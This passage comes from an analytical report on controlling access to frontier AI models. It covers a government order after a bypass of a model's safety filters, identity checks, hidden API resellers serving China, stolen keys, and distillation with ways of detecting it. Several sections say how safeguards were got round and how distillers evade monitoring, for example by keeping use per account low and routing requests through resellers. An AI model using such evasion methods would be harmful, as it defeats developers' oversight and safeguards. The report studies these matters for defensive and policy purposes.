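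Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed nothing special. It tested eight other models on the one exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all could produce the same code. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

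Anthropic's tests are a good response to the specific report, but they don't fully resolve the worry behind it, because Fable has the same abilities as Mythos and only the safeguards restrict them. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually bypass a model's filters across a wide range of tasks. Officials who saw one bypass within days of the release had some reason to fear a worse one.

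Nationality was nevertheless a poor test for this danger. An American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal could, and a foreign intelligence service could work through an American's account. The government probably chose nationality because it was relying on export law, which lets officials restrict what foreigners receive but not withdraw a product from Americans.

The order was doubtful even under export law. Letting a foreigner see controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, but a Fable user sees only answers, not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

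Commerce could argue that distillation lets users extract the technology from a model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet showing that program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

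Anthropic could not block only the users the order covered. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its photo-ID checks covered only some users, and it accepts driving licences, which usually do not show citizenship. A passport could also mislead, because the order did not count lawful US residents as foreign nationals. For example, a German engineer with a green card could lawfully use Fable.

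Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that a company may build a model into its internal tools, so that employees, contractors and affiliates send requests without logging in to Claude. Anthropic might know nothing about these people, even if it knew the company that holds the account well. To comply, it would have needed each business customer to identify and block its own foreign users.

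The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In effect, the government now judged users by their employer instead of their nationality. Anthropic already knew who its Mythos customers were, so the government could restore the more dangerous version while Fable, whose huge user base was largely unidentified, stayed off.

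The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It also promised designated officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, so they could test both before release. Kessler later warned other developers that BIS could limit their models too if they ignored the government's voluntary scheme for early access.

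A developer that collected every user's nationality in advance could obey the next such order more precisely. But it would have to hold identity documents for hundreds of millions of people in case an order came, and those documents would not cover its business customers' staff. A list of approved organisations, with contacts who can vouch for their users, would be much less work. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on one before June, hospitals and power companies might have kept Mythos 5 during those two weeks, though consumers and small businesses would still have lost Fable.

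### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks require people to trust a company they did not choose. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contractor, Persona, collects a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data. If that template leaks, users can't change their faces the way they would change a password. Verification also makes it possible to link a person's name to everything they ask a model, which could deter a whistleblower or a patient with an embarrassing question.

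Anthropic replies that it collects only what it needs and does not use the data to train models. Persona stores the ID and selfie under a contract that limits what it may do with them. Anthropic staff can view the records when necessary, for example to decide an appeal. These promises protect users better against commercial misuse than against a leak or a government demand, because the images still exist and Anthropic will disclose data when the law requires it. Users are better protected by Anthropic's practice of asking only some of them for ID. Limiting checks to dangerous capabilities and suspicious accounts would leave most private conversations unaffected.

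Anthropic's identity check requires a physical, unexpired government photo ID and rejects photocopies and digital IDs, so people whose documents are lost or out of date cannot pass. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers help if they fail, but users still need a valid document.

Nationality and ownership rules exclude people for reasons they cannot change. The Information described a co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude's programming tool after Anthropic announced its ID policy, though he did not know whether the policy was the cause. He switched to OpenAI's equivalent within days. Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion applies to a Chinese company whatever its owners believe, so it is stronger than a judgement about their loyalty. It applies much less to a Chinese student abroad, which is a good reason to base the rule on who controls a company, not on individuals'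 passports.

Strict checks can also harm people who never use the model. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for someone else. In an earlier black market around the identity project Worldcoin, iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. The people recruited bear the risk if a stranger misuses the account in their name. Developers could reduce that harm by treating a verified identity as one piece of evidence and continuing to check whether the account's use fits the person who opened it.

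## Resold API access

A buyer who cannot pass a developer's customer checks can pay someone who already has an account. The reseller forwards the buyer's requests to the model and returns the answers, so the developer deals only with the reseller. The largest known market of this kind serves China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell. Its customers avoid identity checks, but they often cannot tell which model they are using or who else reads their requests.

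### Telling a partner from a hidden reseller

Forwarding requests is not improper in itself, as Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) points out. AWS sells Claude with Anthropic's agreement, and aggregators such as OpenRouter openly offer many developers' models through one account. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit from the German cybersecurity research centre CISPA, calls a service a "shadow API" if it sells indirect access to closed models, gets around the developer's regional limits, uses its own accounts or credits to do so, and does not publish where it sends the requests. Such services also tend to be run by an individual instead of a registered company, to lack terms of service, and to take payment into a personal account.

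| Seller | Whose account reaches the developer | Is the route public? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with a contract to offer the model | The cloud company's, or none if it hosts the model itself | Yes | Partner |
| Aggregator that names its suppliers | Usually the aggregator's | Yes | Disclosed aggregator |
| Gateway that a firm runs for its own staff | The firm's | The firm knows it | Not resale |
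| Broker selling a start-up's unused credits | The start-up's | No | Hidden reseller |
| Relay with a pool of accounts | Accounts in false or borrowed names | No | Hidden reseller |

Disclosure gives the developer a named company that it can question and that could lose its contract, though the developer still may not know every user.

The start-up in the table is the hardest case for customer checks because it may have described itself truthfully to the developer before other people began sending requests through its account. Developers and cloud companies give young companies free credits, and brokers buy the credits those companies do not need. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes offers that founders received and Lenhard's own emails with a broker, who said one account could spend $100,000 a day.

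The audit's test would miss a service that hid its route but sold only to customers in Germany, because it would not bypass a regional limit. The hidden route matters more than the region for control over a model, since the developer cannot tell who is asking whether or not the service bypasses a regional limit.

### A market in layers

Qian divides the Chinese market into three layers. Suppliers at the top register or acquire accounts in bulk and provide the phone numbers, payment cards and identities that keep them open. Relays in the middle, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, take customers' money, spread their requests across a pool of accounts and replace accounts that the AI developer closes. The bottom layer contains the customers, along with retailers who buy access wholesale and resell it in small amounts.

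The market has become specialised. Few participants run more than one or two of these businesses, and most never meet the others. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 26 businesses sponsor the most common relay program. Of these, 15 sell access to models, seven sell connections that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes, and two sell accounts.

Resellers operate fairly openly. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Lawfare lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the buyers, as well as AI companies that want to train on the models' answers.

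*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* separates the criminal parts of this market, such as credit card theft, from those that only breach a contract by violating a developer's terms. Chinese law also forbids unregistered AI services, but Qian reports that small relays usually escape punishment while large ones run more risk. This probably helps keep the market split among many small sellers.

### Prices and sources of income

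Relays commonly charge one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for usage that costs a dollar at Anthropic's official price. Qian puts the usual discount at 70–90%. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* repeats a forum user's claim of 93%. The brokers who wrote to founders offered only 40–50% off. Qian's figures come largely from sellers' listings and Chinese developers' public statements. They are good evidence of asking prices, but not of how much anyone sold or whether customers received the advertised model.

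A seller can undercut the developer this far only by getting the usage for much less than the official price. One way is to buy a flat-rate subscription and split it among several customers, which breaks the plan's terms. Suppose a $200 monthly plan allows usage that would cost $2,000 through the API. A relay that sells the whole allowance at 15% of the official price takes in $300 and keeps $100 after paying for the plan.

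Other sellers pay nothing for their access. Hackaday, summarising earlier research by Lenhard, describes sellers who use up free credits on one new account after another, leave bills unpaid or pay with stolen cards. Some hijack another company's product, such as a customer service chatbot, and send their own customers' requests through it. Each account may provide little access before the developer notices, but sellers can use software to repeat the fraud thousands of times. Nobody has established how much of the market depends on stolen cards.

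A relay can also save money by answering with a cheaper model, or earn more by selling logs of its customers' requests and the answers. Qian suspects that these logs may be worth more than the sales of access, because a rival developer could train on them. Chinese developers say that some relays collect logs for this purpose, but IBTimes UK notes that the systematic sale of logs remains unconfirmed.

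### How large the market is

Team Cymru, an internet security company, has the best count of relays. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data, and the number later passed 80,000. They sat on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. These are counts of servers, not businesses. One seller may run hundreds, and some relays may serve only a group of friends or colleagues.

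Team Cymru also looked at the traffic of 304 relays hosted by a few American companies. Over eight days, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent the relays about 14 terabytes and received more than 7. Seventeen of the relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, sending 58 times as much data as they received back.

The researchers could see the volume but not the requests or answers, so they could not tell what the customers were doing. They thought the volume sent to Anthropic might indicate large-scale automated querying, possibly for distillation. Ordinary programming could also explain it, because a coding assistant sends long stretches of code with each request and may get back only a few changed lines.

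Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relay services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026). Forty accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Services also took payments through Chinese apps such as WeChat and Alipay. The survey counted services, not sales, so it does not support the headline of 方 (2026), *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款*, which gives the figure as 40% of transactions.

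Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are Chinese rise in the days after an American developer releases a model. This suggests that customers want the newest models quickly, though Chainalysis says its data cannot confirm the cause. Chainalysis and Team Cymru both sell services for investigating this kind of activity, which gives them some incentive to report large numbers. Team Cymru's count is easier to check because it gave the relays' addresses to the developers.

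### What the buyer receives

The CISPA audit is the only one of these studies to test the product. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 of which used a hidden reseller. They then searched other published code for the resellers' addresses and identified, in total, 17 services used in 187 papers, more than half of which had passed peer review. This method finds only customers who publish their code, so it provides little information about businesses or criminals.

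The researchers then tested three popular services, each offering the same eight models, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. They identified models by fingerprinting, which means asking a fixed set of questions and matching the style of the answers to a library of known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model, but unusually loosely.

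Chance does not explain this result. When the researchers tested fingerprinting on endpoints they had set up with known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of the correctly labelled endpoints and missed 5% of the substitutes. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 correctly labelled endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

Not every mismatch looks like cheating. In six of the 11 cases, the answers resembled those of a clearly weaker model or one that does not reason at length. For example, two services that advertised GPT-5 appeared to be using a small Chinese open-weight model. In four other cases, the answers resembled those of a larger or newer model from the same family, which would save the seller little money. In the last case, they resembled those of another version of the same DeepSeek model.

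A customer could easily miss a substitution. One service seemed to answer requests for GPT-4o-mini with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B separately, it scored 43% on difficult science questions, compared with 45% for GPT-4o-mini. The gap was obvious only on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14%.

Resold access can also perform badly when the reseller supplies the right model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on medical exam questions through the official API but about 37% through all three resellers. Fingerprinting identified the correct model each time, so a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem. The researchers could not establish why the scores were lower.

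These results cover only three of the 17 services, for a limited period and with models that are now old. A fingerprint match is also probabilistic and does not prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone. The evidence about the sellers is worse for the buyer. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, so a customer who has paid in advance may have nobody to ask for a refund.

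### Who gains control

The buyer gets only one of the five powers, running and directing a model, and only in a weak form. Access lasts until the developer closes the accounts or the reseller disappears. The buyer cannot change the weights, and if the model is genuine, its trained refusals still apply. A model substituted by the reseller does not reliably refuse less either. Zhang and colleagues tried standard tricks for getting past refusals and found that the resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers than the official one, while results for other models varied.

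Resold access hides the buyer from the developer, but the developer still receives every request that reaches its model. The reseller can also read every request, since they all pass through its server, and the most common relay program has a function for auditing prompts. A company that sends source code or customer records through a relay therefore gives a stranger access to them. The reseller could also alter the answers, for example by adding a hidden flaw to a piece of code, which might give someone else control over the buyer's software.

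The developer can no longer tell which requests come from the same person. Suppose 50 strangers share an account, and the relay spreads each one's requests over 20 accounts. A customer planning a cyberattack then leaves a small part of the evidence in each account, mixed with other people's homework and programming. Automatic filters can still stop an openly dangerous request, but the developer can't judge a customer's purpose over time because no account belongs to a single customer. Anthropic relies on such judgements when it vets users for its strongest models.

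Resale also undermines the identity and ownership rules, because the name and location on file belong to the account's supplier or to someone recruited to pass the identity check. The same problem makes location statistics less reliable. In April 2026, Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world, and Qian hints that Chinese customers may account for some of it.

### Stolen keys and criminal use

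Some resold access comes from API keys stolen from customers who don't know about the sale. An API key works like a password, so anyone who copies it can send requests that are charged to its owner. A thief who sells the use of a stolen key at a tenth of the official price costs the owner ten dollars for every dollar the thief earns.

Stolen keys are a worse problem for customer checks than false accounts, because the key's owner passed the checks honestly and the thief's requests appear to come from a trusted customer. If that customer is approved for a less restricted model, the thief might get access to it too, unless the developer requires more than the key.

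In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused one such group of using keys stolen from Microsoft customers to reach OpenAI's models on its cloud, and of selling that access along with ways around the safeguards. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group used. The next month Microsoft named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case shows that investigators can identify sellers, but arresting them is much harder than suing them when they live in different countries.

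It is unclear how much of the wider market depends on theft. Team Cymru believes that account sellers exploit promotional offers and possibly steal credentials. Criminals have the means to find keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November 2026 that AI tools can find a forgotten key within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

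In the same warning, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It blamed the wide availability of automated hacking software, which attackers combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

The NCSC did not say how many of the attackers used resellers and how many used open-weight models. An attacker who lost access to one could often switch to the other, so closing every reseller would probably make these attacks harder without ending them. The attacks also exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) lists some of the NCSC's advice, including limiting the number of requests from each account or key, watching for unusual use, and planting decoy credentials that no honest user would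 touch. These measures would help a company notice a stolen key before a large bill arrives.

### Why the market survives bans

Closing accounts is the simplest remedy, and developers already do it on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that a single network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. But a relay that loses its accounts still has its software, customers and payment system, so it needs only new accounts, which it can buy from several suppliers. If the relay closes, its customers can use public rankings of price and reliability to find another, and its suppliers still have their other buyers.

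A single company doing all this work would be more fragile, because one raid or wave of bans could destroy all of it at once. When the layers are separate, each ban removes a part that somebody else already sells. Jacobs, in *Crypto laundering surged to $82 billion last year*, describes the same pattern among Chinese-language money launderers. After a crackdown on their online marketplaces in 2025, they moved to new channels and rebuilt their networks within weeks.

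Bans can still work if they make each account unprofitable. Suppose an account costs a relay $10 and earns it $2 a day. If the developer takes 20 days to close it, the relay makes $30. If the developer takes only four days, the relay loses $2. Hackaday similarly concludes from Lenhard's research that sellers depend on free or nearly free usage, so anything that raises their costs pushes them towards easier targets. Smaller free credits and faster detection may therefore achieve more than banning more accounts. Both also harm honest customers, who lose free trials and sometimes their accounts.

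### Tracing, sharing and prosecution

Tracing payments and closing payment processors are ways to reach people who change accounts easily. Cryptocurrency ledgers are public, and 方 reports that Chainalysis can use them to connect relays, customers and payment processors even when the money passes through several hands. If many relays use the same processor, closing it would disrupt more of them than closing a single relay would. However, 60 of the 100 services surveyed did not accept cryptocurrency. Tracing sales through WeChat and Alipay would require China's help, and Qian says its government has little interest in stopping Chinese developers from using American models.

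Developers can also share technical traces of a relay, such as its network address, which are known as indicators. If they don't, a relay that Anthropic has discovered can keep using OpenAI's models. Team Cymru has sent the addresses it found to the affected developers and is still searching for new ones. Lists of addresses go out of date quickly, because a relay can move to another host and an innocent customer may then rent its old address. They are probably most useful as a reason to look more closely at an account, not as sufficient grounds for closing it.

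Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the United States already has the tools to act against the sellers themselves. The obvious ones are prosecution and sanctions. Prosecution could frighten suppliers who live in countries that cooperate with American courts, and sanctions could deter banks and payment companies from serving a large relay.

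Prosecutors would have a stronger case over stolen cards, stolen keys and false identities than under export law. Chainalysis describes the relays as evading American export controls, but the standing ban on Chinese customers comes mainly from the developers' own terms. The dispute over the June 2026 order also showed that it is doubtful whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A relay that splits subscriptions it has paid for would be harder to convict, though the developer could sue it for breach of contract.

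Enforcement also requires a named operator, and the audit could not find one for most of the services it identified. Many sellers live in China, where an American indictment would do little more than stop them from travelling. American authorities can reach the American hosting companies, the start-ups that sell their credits and the suppliers of false identities in other countries. Hosting companies are a better target for pressure than anonymous relays because they would risk far more by ignoring a court order.

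None of this reduces demand for the models. Another Lawfare article makes the same objection to using export blacklists, sanctions and prosecutions in response to Chinese open-weight AI. A student in Beijing who cannot buy Claude lawfully will keep looking for a seller until resold access becomes too expensive or a local model becomes good enough. If enforcement were making accounts scarce, the price of genuine resold access should have risen toward the official price. Discounts of 70–90% suggest that accounts were still easy to replace in 2026.

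## Distillation and the monitoring of use

An account holder can save a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms, often through the resellers described above. Such a company pays for answers like any other customer, so once it has an account, the developer can recognise it only by how it uses the model.

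### From answers to a model

A distiller starts with a student model it already holds, which may be open-weight. It writes questions that exercise the skill it wants the student to learn, sends them to a stronger teacher model, and keeps the best answers. It then fine-tunes the student on them until the student produces similar answers.

Distillation can require only a small amount of data. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

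The teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a student attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. Ordinary software can score a sum, but the teacher is useful for tasks that need judgement, such as drafting a legal memo. The student might write eight memos, and the teacher would score each against a list of criteria without writing any itself. Training would then adjust the student's weights to make memos like the best ones more likely.

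The buyer gets all five powers over the student, because it holds the student's weights. If the student has learned the teacher's refusals, the buyer can remove them with further training. The power to exclude others is less valuable than it seems, because a competitor can distil the same teacher.

Distillation gives the buyer no more control over the original model than its account already allowed. The buyer still cannot modify that model, exclude others from it or use it unobserved. When the developer improves the original, the distilled model stays the same until the buyer collects new answers.

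### Anthropic's account of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million requests and answers with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic attributed the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
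| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, image analysis | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

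Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as its arrival time and network address. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which strengthens the attribution. Anthropic detected MiniMax while it was still collecting model outputs. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

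DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces data for training a student model to reason. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, and outsiders cannot check most of its claims because the evidence is in its own logs.

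Other developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had disguised their location to collect ChatGPT's answers, according to Fox News. Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning.

### Washington's accusations and the replies

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memo promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) called these steps reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese developers, and regretted that the memo did not mention chip exports. On 22 April a House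 committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of these firms' development strategy.

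The advisory lists the models each firm used, but some of the details are odd. It says that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after R1. DeepSeek may have used some of the newer models to train later versions of V3, but that would not explain the stated dates. The models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The agencies also say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they present this as an inference and give no direct evidence of state direction.

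Later that month Anthropic published a longer report with larger numbers. According to Inc. Russia, the report attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Both firms had allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own model's and kept the conversations for training.

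These customers did not know that an American company was receiving their questions. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that one customer, whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, asked Moonshot's Kimi whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally.

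Moonshot declined to comment on the report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic also accused, did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. In April, China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander". The Commerce Ministry's reply to the September advisory, which National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates in full, called the claims baseless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and accused Washington of double standards, saying that American firms distil Chinese models too. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

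The charge of double standards has some basis. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, as Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes. But learning from a model whose developer has published the weights is different from using thousands of false accounts to reach one whose developer refuses to sell to you. The ministry's reply called the American developers' geographical restrictions unfair but did not address the false accounts. Distillation itself is not illegal, so the American case rests mainly on fraud and breach of contract.

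### How much a student learns

DeepSeek compared two ways of training a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights in its January 2025 paper on R1. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest after fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, but only 47% when trained instead by reinforcement learning without a teacher. R1 itself solved 79.8%.

Also in early 2025, a team from Stanford and other institutions needed far less data to train a model called s1. The team fine-tuned a similar Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's models. This raised the Qwen model's score on the same contest from 8 problems out of 30 to 15.

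So distillation can transfer a particular skill quickly and cheaply, at least to a student that is already capable. But both teams tested mainly mathematics, science and programming, and both could copy the teacher's full reasoning, which Anthropic tries to prevent. Neither student matched its teacher on the contest. The White House also concedes in its memo that distilled models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

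The student's general knowledge comes from an earlier and much larger stage of training. If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totalled 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are nearly a fifth of the number of examples in its Qwen experiment, so even a small campaign could make a real difference to the final stage of training.

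Estimates of how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress vary widely, and none is quantified. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says that the progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that distilling on this scale requires advanced chips.

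Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle the question for even one model. The White House says Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to make it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that the training data included Claude's answers, but doesn't show how many or who collected them. Researchers quoted in Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* said the accusation lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

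The dates also limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July, five weeks after Fable's release, and the June shutdown took up about half that time. That left Moonshot less than three weeks of public access, enough to improve the last stage of training but hardly enough to build a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer, and the September advisory says it did.

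Distillation has most likely sped up Chinese developers' progress in the skills they targeted, especially coding and agentic tasks, though they would probably have had strong models anyway. A buyer who needs only one skill, like the faction that wants to sort messages, could get most of the benefit without matching the original model in other skills.

### How developers monitor use

Developers first score each request as it arrives, using a classifier, which is usually a small model trained to recognise a particular kind of text. One of Anthropic's classifiers is designed to detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. But a pupil who asks for every step of a proof sends much the same request, so the score alone rarely justifies closing an account.

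Developers can learn more from an account's behaviour over days. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the three agencies advise developers to look for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use immediately, and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. An honest firm that processes documents overnight could show some of these signs too.

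Comparing accounts helps most in detecting distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all exercising the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set. Shared payment methods and network addresses can link the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

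A distiller can still spread its requests over several developers and cloud companies, so that each sees only some of them. In April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began to share data on such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, The Insider reports. The September advisory recommends that cloud companies and aggregators take part as well, though SecureWorld notes that it does not specify who would organise this or what legal protection the participants would have. Sharing also means that a customer whom one developer wrongly suspects could lose access to all the developers' models.

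### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a developer has 2 million accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 950 fraudulent accounts and about 20,000 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but any developer looking for a few distillers among many customers faces the same problem.

| Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
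|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 19,990 | 1,979,010 | 1,999,000 |

The detector raises 950 true alarms and about 20,000 false ones. Although it seems accurate, only 4.5% of the flagged accounts are fraudulent, because honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by 1,999 to 1. If the developer closed every flagged account, it would shut out 21 honest customers for each distiller. Reviewing each flagged account for 15 minutes instead would take staff more than 5,000 hours.

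A further check on the flagged accounts can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the developer looks for payment details shared with other suspicious accounts, and this check catches 80% of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the honest ones. That leaves 760 fraudulent accounts and about 100 honest ones, so nearly nine in ten of the accounts still flagged are fraudulent. But 240 of the original 1,000 fraudulent accounts have now escaped detection.

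This calculation assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, which may not be true. A company whose 200 employees use the same prompt template and pay with the same corporate card could fail both checks. The developer would need to ask the company what it is doing, or compare its use with what it said when it opened the account.

The number of false alarms a developer can tolerate also depends on what it does to the customers it flags. Asking 20,000 honest customers for a photo ID is a nuisance, but cutting them off without warning could stop work at a clinic or a software company.

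### Where monitoring fails

A patient distiller can keep the use of each account low enough to avoid suspicion. Anthropic's February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. In September, Anthropic described a ten-day period in which Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts. If Moonshot spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day.

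Usage limits would not have prevented either campaign. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day per account, 24,000 accounts could collect 16 million answers in a week. But limits force the distiller to obtain more accounts, so they work best if accounts are expensive.

Forwarded customer requests are harder to detect than questions written for training. They vary as much as ordinary use because they come from real users, so a search for repetitive prompts would miss them. The developer has to rely on payment and network links between the accounts, or on a request that happens to reveal which service the customer thought they were using.

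Resellers make distillation even harder to trace. Anthropic found that one reseller had mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests across its pool of accounts. The developer can close the whole pool, but it may not learn which customer was the distiller or how much that customer had collected. Some distillers do not need to send requests at all. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors. This method does not require the buyer to have an account, so Anthropic's detectors would have had no SenseTime account to flag.

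Some business customers have a contractual promise that the host will not keep their requests and answers. The host can still run a classifier while it handles a request and save only a score or a count. But if it recognises a new distillation pattern in May, it cannot search these customers' requests from April, as it can for other customers. It could store a fingerprint of each request that stays similar when someone rewords the text, but the fingerprint would reveal something about the content and might break the promise. A sensible compromise is to offer the promise only to customers whose identity and ownership the developer has checked thoroughly, since it will have less chance to correct a mistake later.

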